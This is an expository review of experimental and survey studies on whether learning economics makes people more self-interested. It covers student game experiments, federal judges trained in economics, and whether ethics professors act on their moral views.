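In the ultimatum and dictator games, the students divided $20. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got $10 each and two defectors got $5 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $20 and the cooperator got nothing. In the public goods game, four players had $20 each and the experimenters multiplied the total contributions by 1.5, so a player got back 37.5 cents for each dollar she contributed. Nobody learned any results until the end, when the experimenters drew one decision at random and paid the students for it.

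Ifcher and Zarghamee were most interested in a text headed "How to play games such as those you just played". Students read that economists assume everyone is self-interested and tries to maximise their own payment, and that a player can find her best choice by working through everything her opponent might do. The text then gave worked examples for the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum example, the responder should accept any offer, because accepting always pays more than refusing.

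Other students read a text with the same heading about how people had played these games in experiments. For example, proposers at the University of British Columbia had offered an average of about 45 percent of their money. The control group read about how economists design such games, without any advice or information about how people behave.

| | Self-interest lesson | Control lesson | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
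|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.37 → $7.76 | −$3.45 (−4.59 to −2.31) |
| Ultimatum game, smallest acceptable offer | $4.37 → $2.65 | $4.69 → $4.01 | −$1.19 (−2.15 to −0.23) |
| Dictator game, gift | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.07 → $4.72 | −$1.43 (−2.41 to −0.45) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, defections | 59% → 82% | 63% → 74% | +12 points (0 to +24) |
| Public goods game, contribution | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.83 → $6.45 | −$0.62 (−1.76 to +0.52) |

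The effect is the change after the self-interest lesson minus the change after the control lesson, and the intervals follow from the published standard errors. (The effect on the smallest acceptable offer doesn't quite match the averages, because some students gave no clear minimum in one of the two rounds.)

The self-interest lesson clearly changed behaviour in the ultimatum and dictator games. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is weaker. Defections rose by 23 percentage points after the self-interest lesson and by 11 points in the control group, and the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among students who had answered every comprehension question about the game correctly.

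Ifcher and Zarghamee found no effect in the public goods game. They suggest that their sample may have been too small to detect one, or that students did not see how to apply a lesson about a single opponent to a game with four players. The confidence interval includes a fall of $1.76, so a moderate effect is possible.

The text about real behaviour changed almost nothing, which is unsurprising because the students who read it were already offering about 40 percent, close to the other people's offers described in the text.

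### Goals, cues and understanding

Gifts in the dictator game fell by more than a third, although the lesson never mentioned this game. The result was the same among students who had answered all the comprehension questions correctly. If the lesson had only helped students understand the games, it should have had little effect in this one, because a dictator who gives away $5 already knows that she could have kept it.

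The self-interest lesson also didn't make proposers richer, as a better understanding of the ultimatum game should have. Proposers who had read it earned $9.46 on average, compared with $9.73 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The lesson halved the average earnings of the responders matched with them, from $7.27 to $3.64. Responders refused 34 percent of offers from proposers who had read the lesson, compared with 15 percent in the control group. The lesson had told proposers that a responder should accept any offer, but most of their partners had read a different text, and many of them still turned down low offers.

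Pessimism about other players can't be the whole explanation either, because neither a dictator nor a responder deciding which offers to accept needs to predict what anyone else will do. Ifcher and Zarghamee conclude that the assumption of self-interest was enough to change behaviour without any change in what students expected of others.

The experiment still can't separate two explanations. The students may have come to care less about the other player, or they may have taken the lesson as a cue about what to do. They played some games, read a text from the experimenters about how to play such games, and then played the games again. A cooperative student could reasonably have treated the text as an instruction. In the rule-following experiments described earlier, more than half of the participants obeyed an arbitrary rule even though it cost them money, whereas following this lesson usually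 meant keeping more.

Ifcher and Zarghamee tried to reduce this pressure by presenting everything on screen, with no lecturer. They also argue that the same pressure exists in real classrooms, where students may take a lecturer's assumptions as advice. This is a fair point about teaching, but students who follow a lecturer's cue in class may not follow it elsewhere.

Before the first round of games, Ifcher and Zarghamee gave each student $5, any part of which she could donate to a university fund used mostly for scholarships. They did not repeat the offer after the lesson. Doing so would have helped, because students who had become more selfish should have given less the second time, while students who were only following advice about games would have had no particular reason to.

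### A semester of microeconomics

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a whole course in *Does studying economics make you selfish?* They followed students in four intermediate microeconomics classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and used a large nutrition class for comparison. According to Girardi, 207 of the 295 students enrolled completed an online survey at both the beginning and end of the semester.

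The survey included a dictator game and a trust game, both with real money. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. The researchers also paid students for correctly guessing what others would do, which gave them a reason to answer honestly instead of trying to sound worldly or kind.

Some students took a conventional economics course, and others took one that the researchers call "post-Walrasian". The name refers to the economist Léon Walras, whose model of perfectly competitive markets is central to conventional courses. If learning the textbook picture of self-interest changes students, the conventional course should have had the larger effect.

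At the start of the semester, the economics students were slightly less generous than the nutrition students and had a much better opinion of markets. The two groups changed by similar amounts over the semester. Girardi and colleagues found no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about other people's self-interest, whichever course the students took.

The best guide to how large an effect Girardi and colleagues could have missed is their result on a question about immigration. In an earlier version of the study, with 202 students, they found that economics students had become less opposed to strict limits on immigration, by an estimated 0.33 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). The standard error was 0.13, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.58, or about 0.25 on either side of the estimate. If their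 estimates for the games are about as precise, an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a fall in generosity of a quarter of a standard deviation.

In Ifcher and Zarghamee's dictator game, a quarter of a standard deviation was about $1.15 out of $20. Their short self-interest lesson reduced gifts by $1.43, or about 0.31 standard deviations. On the same assumption about precision, Girardi and colleagues' semester study would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large. Their study is therefore some evidence that a course has less effect than the short lesson did, but it doesn't rule out a similar effect on giving. The lesson's effect on ultimatum offers was larger, at more than 0.9 standard deviations. The semester study would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size, but its survey did not include the ultimatum game.

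Students usually take an introductory economics course before an intermediate one, so earlier teaching may explain some of the difference that Girardi and colleagues attribute to selection. Students who have already absorbed the *homo economicus* model also have less room to change.

### Economics that students did not choose

In *Economic education at the expense of indoctrination?*, Kaiser and Oberrauch (2021) studied a reform in south-west Germany that made economics compulsory in higher-track secondary schools, so students could not select themselves into the course. They compared students who had the new lessons with the previous year's students, who had not.

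After one year, only students who had started with high scores did better on a test of economic knowledge, but after two years students of all levels did. Kaiser and Oberrauch found no change in social preferences or in students' attitudes to profit and markets. Nor did students report handling their own money differently, although economics lessons might be expected to affect that more than social preferences. But teenagers may have few financial decisions to make, and the two cohorts could have differed in other ways.

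Eisenkopf and Sulser (2013), in *How to Improve Economic Understanding?*, randomly assigned whole high school classes to learn economics with a classroom experiment, learn it without one, or receive no training. Both forms of teaching considerably improved students' understanding. Neither had a robust effect on their political opinions or on their social preferences, which Eisenkopf and Sulser measured partly through decisions with real incentives.

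This is better evidence about ordinary teaching than the Santa Clara experiment, because the students had real lessons and weren't given a guide to the games they were about to play. But randomising whole classes gives less precise results than randomising the same number of individual students, since classmates share a teacher and influence each other. A small effect could therefore have gone unnoticed.

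Chen, Lin and Wang (2021) also tried to account for students choosing their own subject, using cut-offs in China's college admission system, according to *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025). Students just above and just below a cut-off should be very similar, even if only those above it get into the subject they wanted. Chen and colleagues found no difference between economics students and others in trust, dictator and ultimatum games.

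### Comparing students at different stages

Petersen and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They compared 218 first-term and final-term students of business administration and social work at three universities in Berlin. The University of Hagen published their working paper in 2025, but the data are from 2010.

The students played a dictator game with €10 and several versions of a three-player game. In the latter, the first player received €15 and passed some of it to the second, who decided how much to pass to the third. Every student played as the second player. The table shows how much smaller a share business students gave than first-term social work students, in percentage points, after adjusting for age and sex.

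| | First-term business students | Final-term business students |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | −10.7 | −17.7 |
| First player passed on €5 of €15 | −3.2 | −15.4 |
| First player passed on €12 of €15 | −8.7 | −11.0 |

New business students were less generous than new social work students, and final-term business students were less generous still. New and final-term business students differed most when the first player had been selfish. Petersen and colleagues suggest that economic training makes students more willing to follow a selfish example. Social work students changed very little, perhaps because they already gave close to half when they started.

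These results have the usual weakness of comparing different students at different stages. The researchers recruited new students at introductory sessions and older students in particular courses, and some of the more generous business students may have dropped out. Petersen and colleagues think this unlikely, because new and final-term students had similar scores on questionnaires about general values. But with 60 students or fewer in each group, the questionnaires could have missed a moderate difference, and people with the same general values can behave differently with money.

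Some of the reported standard errors are also hard to believe. Petersen and colleagues give a standard error of only 0.6 points for the 10.7-point gap in the dictator game. With 60 people in one group and 47 in the other, several points would be more typical. They calculated the errors by clustering participants according to where and how they were recruited, which is unreliable when there are only a few clusters. The large differences in the game with the mean first player would probably still be statistically significant under a more cautious calculation, but the 7-point change in the dictator game might not be.

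Studies of business and law students also disagree, seemingly because their designs differ. Rosengart, Hirsch and Nitzl (*Self-selection and socialisation effects of business and legal studies*, 2020) gave new and senior students in both subjects three decisions on paper, each trading off efficiency against fairness, and reported effects of both selection and training. Miragaya Casillas, Aguayo Estremera and Ruiz Villaverde (*Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?*, 2025) followed students at the University of Granada over time. They found that business students differed from law students mainly because of selection, and found no evidence that a standard microeconomics course had an effect.

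The Granada study is better designed to detect change, but it measures self-interest and concern for others with a new psychological scale. Such scales usually record what people say about themselves, so the result is mostly about the choices they say they would make.

### Exam scores and contributions

If learning economics makes students less cooperative, those who learn it best should perhaps cooperate least. Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman (2022) tested this at the University of Lodz in Poland in *Are economic majors “indoctrinated” by their education?* They compared 208 economics students' marks in microeconomics with their contributions in a public goods game, which 78 students from other subjects also played.

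In a study by Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman, students read that their department was organising a game to celebrate the end of the exam term. Each student would get ten tokens, worth one zloty each in the campus cafés, and could put any number into a common fund. The university would double the fund and share it equally. The researchers took comments such as "It's only 10 zlotys" as a sign that students found the story believable.

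First-year economics students contributed 4.72 tokens on average and second-years 4.65, compared with 6.31 for students from other subjects. One in five economics students kept all their tokens, but only one in twenty-five of the others did. Exam marks were almost unrelated to contributions. The correlations with marks on game theory questions were −0.04 for first-years and −0.09 for second-years, and with overall marks they were −0.07 and −0.02. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means higher marks always went with lower contributions.) Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman reached the same conclusion in an earlier study in 2021.

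The marks show that a student can work out the selfish answer in an exam and still contribute to the fund. They are less useful for deciding whether courses have an effect, because everyone in the class heard the same lectures, and even a student who was weak at game theory could have picked up the idea that people are selfish. With about 100 students in each year, the data are also compatible with true correlations of −0.2 or slightly stronger.

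Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman attribute the gap between economics students and others to selection, because the gap already existed in the first year. But two of their three survey periods fell in January or later, so many of the first-year students had probably studied some microeconomics by then. They also mention a much larger Danish study, by Kaiser, Pedersen and Koch (2018), which found evidence of both selection and training among 1,371 students.

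A systematic review, Miragaya Casillas et al. (2023), concluded that economics students are more self-interested than others, but warned that most studies had surveyed students only once. According to a later article by the same Granada researchers, most results favour selection and reject training. However, counting results this way gives too much weight to small studies, because a study too small to detect an effect counts against training as much as one that could have detected it easily.

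### What economics students expect of other people

A course might make students more cynical about other people without changing their own goals. Gerlach tested whether expectations could explain the difference between economics students and others, using the experiment described earlier, in which students divided £12 and a third player could overrule them. The 165 participants were undergraduates at a British university. The table shows average amounts for the receiver.

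| | Economics | Arts | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students offered | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| What they expected others to offer them | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| What they thought was fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |

Economics students and other students both thought a fair offer was about £5, but the economics students offered, and expected to receive, less than £3. Gerlach estimated that the gap in offers would shrink by about 53 percent if economics students had the same expectations as the others. This is an upper estimate if some students' own offers shaped their expectations, which Gerlach admits is possible.

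Nearly half of the gap is still unexplained, and another part of the experiment suggests that economics students may also have had different priorities. Students in the third role who saw an offer they considered unfair could give up £2 to change it. Only 16 percent of economics students did so, compared with 48 percent of arts students and 60 percent of science students. Gerlach thinks that people who don't expect others to follow a norm feel less need to enforce it, but these students had already seen the offer and didn't have to guess what it would be. A simpler explanation is that economics students cared more about keeping the £2.

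The evidence that economics students cared as much about fairness as other students is also rather weak. They mentioned it in 48 percent of their explanations, compared with 67 percent for arts students and 59 percent for science students. With only 42 economics students, Gerlach could neither distinguish this gap from chance nor rule out a substantial difference.

Gerlach tested students only once, so the economics students may have been more pessimistic before they enrolled. Espín and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 2010 survey of 600 University of Granada students. First-year students in economics and business were already less likely than others to say they worried about people with less money, and the gap was similar among older students. By contrast, first-year students in all subjects gave similar answers when asked whether higher unemployment benefits would make fewer people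 willing to work. Among older students, those in economics and business were much more likely to agree.

Espín and colleagues conclude that economics attracts less compassionate students and then teaches them to expect selfishness from others. But the statement about benefits is a poor measure of cynicism. A student may agree with it because it is the standard textbook answer, or because she favours free markets, as Espín and colleagues accept. She could believe benefits affect employment and still expect a classmate to share £12 fairly.

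Girardi and colleagues measured expectations more directly, by paying for accurate guesses about how people would play, and found no discernible change over the semester. Espín and colleagues report that in an early draft of that study, economics students' expectations became slightly but not significantly more pessimistic. Economics students seem to expect less generosity than other students do, which probably explains some of the difference in how they play. There is much less evidence that they learn these expectations from their courses.

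### Why a short lesson can have more effect than a semester

Timing is the simplest explanation. Students at Santa Clara made their choices within an hour of the lesson, whereas students who play a dictator game at the end of a semester may not have thought about self-interested players for weeks. This would explain why brief exposure might have only a temporary effect, as Girardi and colleagues suggest.

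The Santa Clara data offer some support. Of the 87 students who read the self-interest lesson, 43 had already studied game theory or taken an economics course at the university. If that earlier study had permanently changed how they played, the lesson should have affected them less. But they cut their gifts in the dictator game by $1.63, compared with $1.93 for the others, and defections rose by 23 percentage points in both groups. In the ultimatum game, the experienced students lowered the smallest offer they would accept by much more than the others did. Most of them had presumably met the idea of self-interested players before, so the lesson may have mainly reminded them of it.

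The groups were small, and the lesson could have been more explicit than anything in the students' earlier courses. But Espín and colleagues mention another experiment that fits this account. Molinsky and colleagues (2012) found that people gave bad news less compassionately after merely being reminded of economic ideas. Many results of this kind have proved hard to repeat, so it would be unwise to rely on that experiment alone.

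The lesson also matched the test much more closely than an ordinary course does. Its heading referred to the games the students had just played, and it used two of them as worked examples. The largest effect was on offers in one of those games. Microeconomics students spend most of the semester on consumers, firms and prices, and have to work out for themselves that any of it applies to sharing money with a stranger. Ifcher and Zarghamee suspect that even the Santa Clara students had trouble applying the lesson to a group of four. If so, students who have taken only an ordinary course may find it even harder to apply what they learned.

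A full course also includes ideas that could make students less self-interested. Ifcher and Zarghamee wrote a lesson that concentrated on self-interest and left out the theory that markets can turn it to everyone's benefit. A semester gives students time to learn how trade helps both sides and why it depends on people keeping their word. Girardi and colleagues suggest that such lessons may cancel out the effect of teaching *homo economicus*. Their suggestion goes back to eighteenth-century writers such as Montesquieu, who thought that commerce made people gentler. It is plausible, but an overall effect near zero could also mean that neither influence did much.

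The first question Ifcher and Zarghamee list for future research is how long the effect lasts. They could answer it by inviting their students back after a month and asking a random half to reread the text before playing again. Students who had not reread the text should play much like the control group if the lesson was only a reminder, but should still give less if it changed what they cared about.

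## Economics taught to law students and judges

Law schools teach economics as a way to decide other people's disputes, such as whether a factory should pay for an accident it could have prevented only at enormous cost. Researchers have studied the effect of this teaching on two groups who had chosen law rather than economics: Yale law students, whom the school assigned to teachers at random, and federal judges who took an economics course while already on the bench.

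### Random teachers at Yale

Every new student at Yale Law School takes contracts and torts (the law of accidents and other injuries) in the first term. The school assigns students to teachers at random, and the teachers design their own courses. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) write in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* that an economist teaching contracts tends to concentrate on deals between firms and on efficiency, while a philosopher is more likely to discuss consumers, employees and fairness between the parties.

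In April 2007 the researchers recruited 67 students, 66 of whom could name their first-term teachers. They classified the teachers mainly by their graduate degrees. Twenty-one students had at least one economist and no humanities teacher, 19 had at least one humanities teacher and no economist, and the other 26 had both kinds or neither.

Each student then played a modified dictator game 50 times, dividing tokens worth 25 cents each with an anonymous student. In an ordinary dictator game, giving away a dollar always costs a dollar, but here the price changed from round to round. Suppose you can keep up to 100 tokens or give away up to 50. Each token you give then costs you two. If you can instead keep up to 50 or give away up to 100, each token you give costs you half a token. The table shows what percentage of the budget three imaginary people would spend on the other player.

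| | Giving is expensive | Giving is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the most for herself | 0 | 0 |
| Wants equal payoffs | 67 | 33 |
| Wants the largest total | 0 | 100 |

The person who wants equality ends with about 33 tokens for each player in both rounds, but must spend more of her budget to do so when giving is expensive. The person who wants the largest total gives only when giving is cheap. The average share that someone spends on the other player therefore measures how selfish she is, which is all that an ordinary dictator game measures. The way the share changes with the price of giving measures whether she prefers equality or efficiency.

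These are the percentages that the students spent on the other player:

| Students' teachers | Giving expensive | Price about equal | Giving cheap | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 8.9 | 11.2 | 22.7 | 14.3 |
| Neither, or one of each | 14.5 | 15.2 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| Humanities teacher | 24.4 | 24.6 | 30.1 | 26.5 |

(The original table of averages seems to swap the labels of two groups, but the text and the numbers of students make the right order clear.)

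Students taught by economists were more selfish, and they also cut their giving by more when it became expensive. Both differences were only just statistically significant, but they remained so when Fisman and colleagues left out the 22 students who had kept practically everything in nearly every round. Unlike the students at Santa Clara, who played again within the hour, these students had finished the courses months or even years earlier.

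To test whether the economists' students were only quicker to spot the efficient division, the researchers had everyone play another 50 rounds in which the screen marked the division with the largest total, the division with equal payoffs and a compromise between them. The two groups still responded differently to the price of giving. But students in both groups also seemed to follow their principles more when doing so cost them less. When giving was expensive, the largest total meant keeping everything, and the economists' students chose it more often with the labels (82 percent of the time, up from 71). When giving was cheap, the largest total meant giving everything away, and they chose it less often (4 percent, down from 7). With the labels, the humanities teachers' students chose equal payoffs twice as often as before when giving was cheap, but slightly less often when it was expensive.

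However, random assignment does not separate the effect of economics from the effect of the people who taught it. The 66 students took 38 courses with economists, and Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, taught 22 of these. Daniel Markovits, one of the three researchers, taught 19 of the 36 courses with humanities teachers. The study therefore largely compares two professors, who no doubt differed in other ways besides their views of efficiency.

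A critic on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy questions what the game measures, since someone may play to win in a game with classmates and still vote for redistribution. That is possible, but Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, found that people's choices between equality and efficiency in such games help predict their political decisions.

### A course for federal judges

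In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began inviting federal judges to an economics course in Florida. The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Classes sometimes ran from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the judges studied supply and demand, property rights, expected utility, regulation and basic statistics. Corporations and conservative foundations provided much of the funding. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

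Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated how the course affected judges' work. In the federal system, district judges run trials and sentence offenders, while circuit judges hear appeals in panels of three. Both kinds of court assign cases to judges more or less at random. The researchers used the difference-in-differences method, with roughly this model:

$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma\,Post_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijct}$$

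Here $Y_{ijct}$ is what judge $j$ did in case $i$, on court $c$ in year $t$. As in the regression for microeconomics students, each judge has her own constant, $\alpha_j$. Each court also has a constant for each year, $\alpha_{ct}$, which accounts for anything that affected the whole court that year. $Post_{jt}$ is 1 once the judge has attended the course, so $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of attending. The main analysis includes only judges who attended at some point, and compares each judge's change with that of colleagues on the same court who had already attended or had not yet.

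The researchers scored circuit judges' opinions by how close their language was to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". They also recorded circuit judges' votes against the federal agencies that enforce labour and environmental law, and whether district judges sent convicted offenders to prison. The table gives estimates from the October 2024 manuscript of the article, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the manuscript's standard errors. The first two columns cover the five or six years before and after the course, and the last covers all years.

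| | Main estimate | Every case counts equally | Including judges who never attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language (standard deviations) | +0.36 (0.10 to 0.61) | +0.10 (−0.07 to 0.27) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) |
| Votes against the agencies (percentage points) | +16 (3 to 29) | −1 (−6 to 4) | +10 (4 to 16) |
| Prison sentences (percentage points) | +6 (1 to 12) | +7 (3 to 10) | +4 (1 to 8) |

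By the main estimates, judges who had taken the course wrote more like economists, voted against the agencies more often and sent more offenders to prison. The effect on language was short-lived, and its estimated size over the judges' whole careers was close to zero.

The main estimates weight each judge's year equally, so a year with one labour case counts as much as a year with twenty. If every vote counts equally, the effect on agency votes disappears. Ash and colleagues suggest this is partly because the effect was larger in the early years, when judges had fewer cases. That is a good explanation for the language result, but their estimate for agency votes is almost the same before 1987 as over the whole period. Judges also voted against these agencies 87 percent of the time on average, which leaves little room for a rise of 16 points.

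The published claims have become more modest. A 2017 draft by Ash, Chen and Naidu reported that judges picked up economics language from colleagues who had attended the course, and the abstract of a later working paper listed weaker antitrust enforcement among the effects. The 2024 manuscript has little evidence of either.

### Other reasons the rulings might have changed

A judge who was already becoming sceptical of regulation might have signed up for the course for that reason. The organisers admitted judges in order of application, and from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck. Ash and colleagues found that Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend but did not attend at noticeably different times from Democratic appointees. Age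 did predict the timing. When they controlled for the characteristics that predicted timing, the estimate for agency votes was 14 points and no longer quite statistically significant in the short run.

This defence has two weaknesses. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already changing before they attended. The earlier trend disappears when the researchers allow each judge a separate trend, but they accept that some judges may have been becoming more conservative anyway. The sentencing records begin only in 1992, after the years when the course was full, so its waiting list does little to support the sentencing result, although that result is otherwise the steadiest of the three.

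The judges may have learned politics along with economics. George Priest, who regularly taught on the course, recalled that its liberal economists mostly covered unfamiliar technical topics, and remarked that a liberal teaching supply and demand "is hardly dangerous". One conservative lecturer told the judges he would refuse to use a capsule that could magically clean the air of Los Angeles, because cleaner air would raise the rents of poor black residents.

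Ash and colleagues checked whether the judges had become more conservative in general. The results hardly changed when they allowed for year-to-year shifts among each party's appointees. In a small sample of cases that experts had coded by hand, conservative votes rose by 30 points in labour and regulation cases and by 6 points in other cases. The 6-point rise could easily be due to chance, but the true rise could also be as large as 20 points, so the researchers are too confident when they say there was no effect in those other cases. The 30-point estimate also depends on which years are included, and falls to 5 points when all years are counted.

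The estimated rise in prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes (5 points) than for other crimes (8 points), though the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, judges may have been responding to Friedman's specific arguments, since he always began his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs. Judges who had simply become tougher would presumably have been tougher on drug crimes too.

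Social ties are much harder to rule out. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel, invited the judges' families, and later sent the judges reading material and invitations to more events. Republican appointees who had attended were more likely than others to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Two of the researchers stress in *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, an article for the LPE Project, that the judges got more out of the programme than two weeks of lectures. The estimates are best read as the effect of the whole programme, including its social side.

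Finally, American courts became more conservative in the same years, and economics spread through law schools, clerks and legal journals. The constant for each court and year removes any change that all the judges on a court shared. Changes in the mix of cases are also unlikely to explain the results, since judges were no more likely to hear or write opinions in economics cases after attending than before.

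The spread of economics is a bigger problem for the language result, which disappears when the comparison includes judges who never attended. Ash and colleagues argue that these judges are a poor comparison group because they were learning economics elsewhere, and younger judges may well have studied it in law school. If so, the course taught some judges economics a little sooner than others learned it.

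### Rulings and private choices

The estimated effects on judges are open to doubt, but they are larger than those for most university courses, where studies have found little or no effect on how students share money. One likely reason is that judges have to give reasons for their rulings and can draw those reasons from economics.

Suppose someone is hurt at a factory that had no safety fence. A fence would have cost $1,000 a year, and each year there was a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $50,000. The economic test of negligence compares the cost of the precaution with the expected loss, which here is 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 a year. The fence would have cost more than the expected loss, so by this test the factory was not negligent. A judge who learns the test can use it to decide the case and give it as her reason.

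A student deciding how to divide $10 gets much less help from game theory than a judge gets from economics. She can learn that a self-interested player would keep it all, but she could probably have guessed that, and it gives her no reason to be self-interested if she wants to be fair. Her choice also affects how much money she gets, whereas a federal judge has a job for life and earns the same whoever wins.

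Judges who took the course said it influenced how they decided cases. Circuit Judge Paul Michel wrote that it gave him "a principled basis for deciding close cases". District Judge Anthony Alaimo thought it mattered most where the evidence could support either result. Another district judge, Robert Carter, called himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. These comments come from a history by a former director of the course, so they are probably more favorable than average.

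The explanation fits the results on regulation better than those on sentencing. Economists had criticised labour and environmental regulation at length, so a judge could take an argument against an agency more or less directly from the lectures. But the course said little about criminal law, and economics doesn't clearly favour prison. Harsher sentences may deter crime, but prison is expensive for taxpayers and prisoners' families, and the economist Gary Becker's analysis of punishment favoured fines. So if the course did lead judges to imprison more people, they were not just applying a rule they had learned there.

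The Yale study also complicates the contrast, because its students did change how they divided money in private. But besides teaching self-interest as a prediction, their teachers had spent a term arguing about whether efficiency or equality should guide the law, and those arguments can apply to dividing tokens as well as to contracts.

Comparing the two literatures is only suggestive, because judges and students differ in age and in what they studied and for how long. A better test would ask the same judges, before and after a course, to rule on an invented case and to share money with a stranger. There is some evidence from outside the courts that training changes professional decisions, but it doesn't cover personal ones. Ash and colleagues cite Shlomit Azgad-Tromer and Eric Talley (2017), who found that utility regulators set prices closer to those implied by standard financial theory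 after a training programme in finance.

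## What philosophers say and what they do

Judges apply economics to other people's disputes, but moral philosophers often argue about choices they face themselves. A philosopher who concludes that eating meat is wrong can stop eating it. If studying a principle closely makes people follow it, professional ethicists should behave differently from their colleagues.

Schwitzgebel and Rust have spent years checking whether philosophers do what they say people should do. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The questions covered eight moral issues: belonging to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating organs and blood, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and answering surveys honestly.

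Schwitzgebel and Rust describe their method in detail in an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). They wrote to 980 professors in five US states, and 58 percent replied. The professors rated actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" before answering questions about their own behaviour. The online version had no back button, so online respondents could not change their ratings after reporting what they did themselves.

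### Eating meat

Schwitzgebel and Rust had the best chance of finding a difference on eating meat and giving to charity, because ethicists write a lot about both and it is easy to tell whether someone has acted on her conclusions. The table shows percentages of each group. "Meat" means the meat of mammals.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating meat is morally bad | 60 | 45 | 19 |
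| Ate meat at their last evening meal | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Say they never eat meat | 27 | 20 | 13 |
| Think a typical professor should give to charity | 91 | 76 | 75 |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income | 66 | 42 | 63 |
| Think regularly giving blood is good | 84 | 80 | 72 |
| Say they gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13 | 14 | 10 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy and 33 percent of other philosophers.

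The survey also asked how many meals with meat people ate each week. Schwitzgebel explained in a blog post, *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009), that he and Rust expected answers about one particular dinner to be more accurate if people were fudging. Some people do seem to have fudged the weekly figure. Of those who claimed to eat meat once a week, 21 percent reported eating it at their last dinner, when we would expect at most 14 percent (one day in seven). But only two of the 110 people who said they never ate meat reported having it at that dinner, so the higher share of vegetarians among ethicists is harder to dismiss.

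It is tempting to conclude that the ethicists' principles had no connection with what they ate, but the figures don't show that. Among professors outside philosophy, 23 percent of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last dinner, compared with 51 percent of the rest. If ethicists' opinions had gone with the same habits, we would expect

$$0.60 \times 23 + 0.40 \times 51 \approx 34$$

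percent of them to have eaten meat, which is close to the actual 37 percent. The difference in behaviour between the groups is small largely because many people who condemn meat still eat it sometimes, while people who see nothing wrong with it often have something else for dinner.

The sample was also too small to measure the difference precisely. A later summary, Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), gives a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from ethicists eating meat 18.5 percentage points less often than professors outside philosophy to 2.2 points more often. This range does not rule out a substantial effect.

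On charity, ethicists again had stricter views. Among people who thought a typical professor should give something, ethicists' average answer was 5.9 percent of income, compared with 4.8 percent among other philosophers and professors outside philosophy. But ethicists who gave reported giving an average of 3.7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for professors outside philosophy and 2.6 percent for other philosophers.

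Schwitzgebel and Rust also tested generosity directly by promising half of the people they contacted a $10 donation to charity for a completed survey. The offer raised the response rate from 59 to 67 percent among philosophers who were not ethicists, but ethicists responded at a rate of 59 percent with or without it. The non-ethicist philosophers, who had reported giving the least, were the only group the offer clearly affected, and even that result was barely significant. Ten dollars may have been too little to show much about anyone's generosity.

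### Votes, emails and membership lists

For three of the issues, Schwitzgebel and Rust checked what the professors did without asking them. Public records showed that ethicists, other philosophers and other professors all voted about 1.1 times a year. The American Philosophical Association's membership list included 67 percent of the ethicists who answered the survey and 69 percent of the other philosophers. The researchers also sent each professor up to three emails that seemed to come from students, asking about things like office hours. Across more than 3,000 emails, ethicists answered 62 percent, other philosophers 59 percent and other professors 58 percent, differences that could easily be due to chance.

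These checks also show how unreliable people's accounts of themselves can be. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and who definitely received all three messages, only 31 percent answered them all. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised, which would explain part of the gap. Of the ethicists missing from the membership list, 44 percent said they were members. Professors who thought it was wrong to ignore students' emails answered 63 percent of the messages, compared with 61 percent for those who didn't think so.

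Schwitzgebel and Rust did not find that ethicists live up to their own principles better than other professors do. Across all the issues, the average correlation between people's views and their behavior was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy, which are too similar to tell apart. Ethicists did seem more consistent on voting, where the correlation between how good people thought voting was and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. But for charity, the correlation between what people thought professors should give and what they gave was 0.33 for ethicists and 0.62 for professors outside philosophy.

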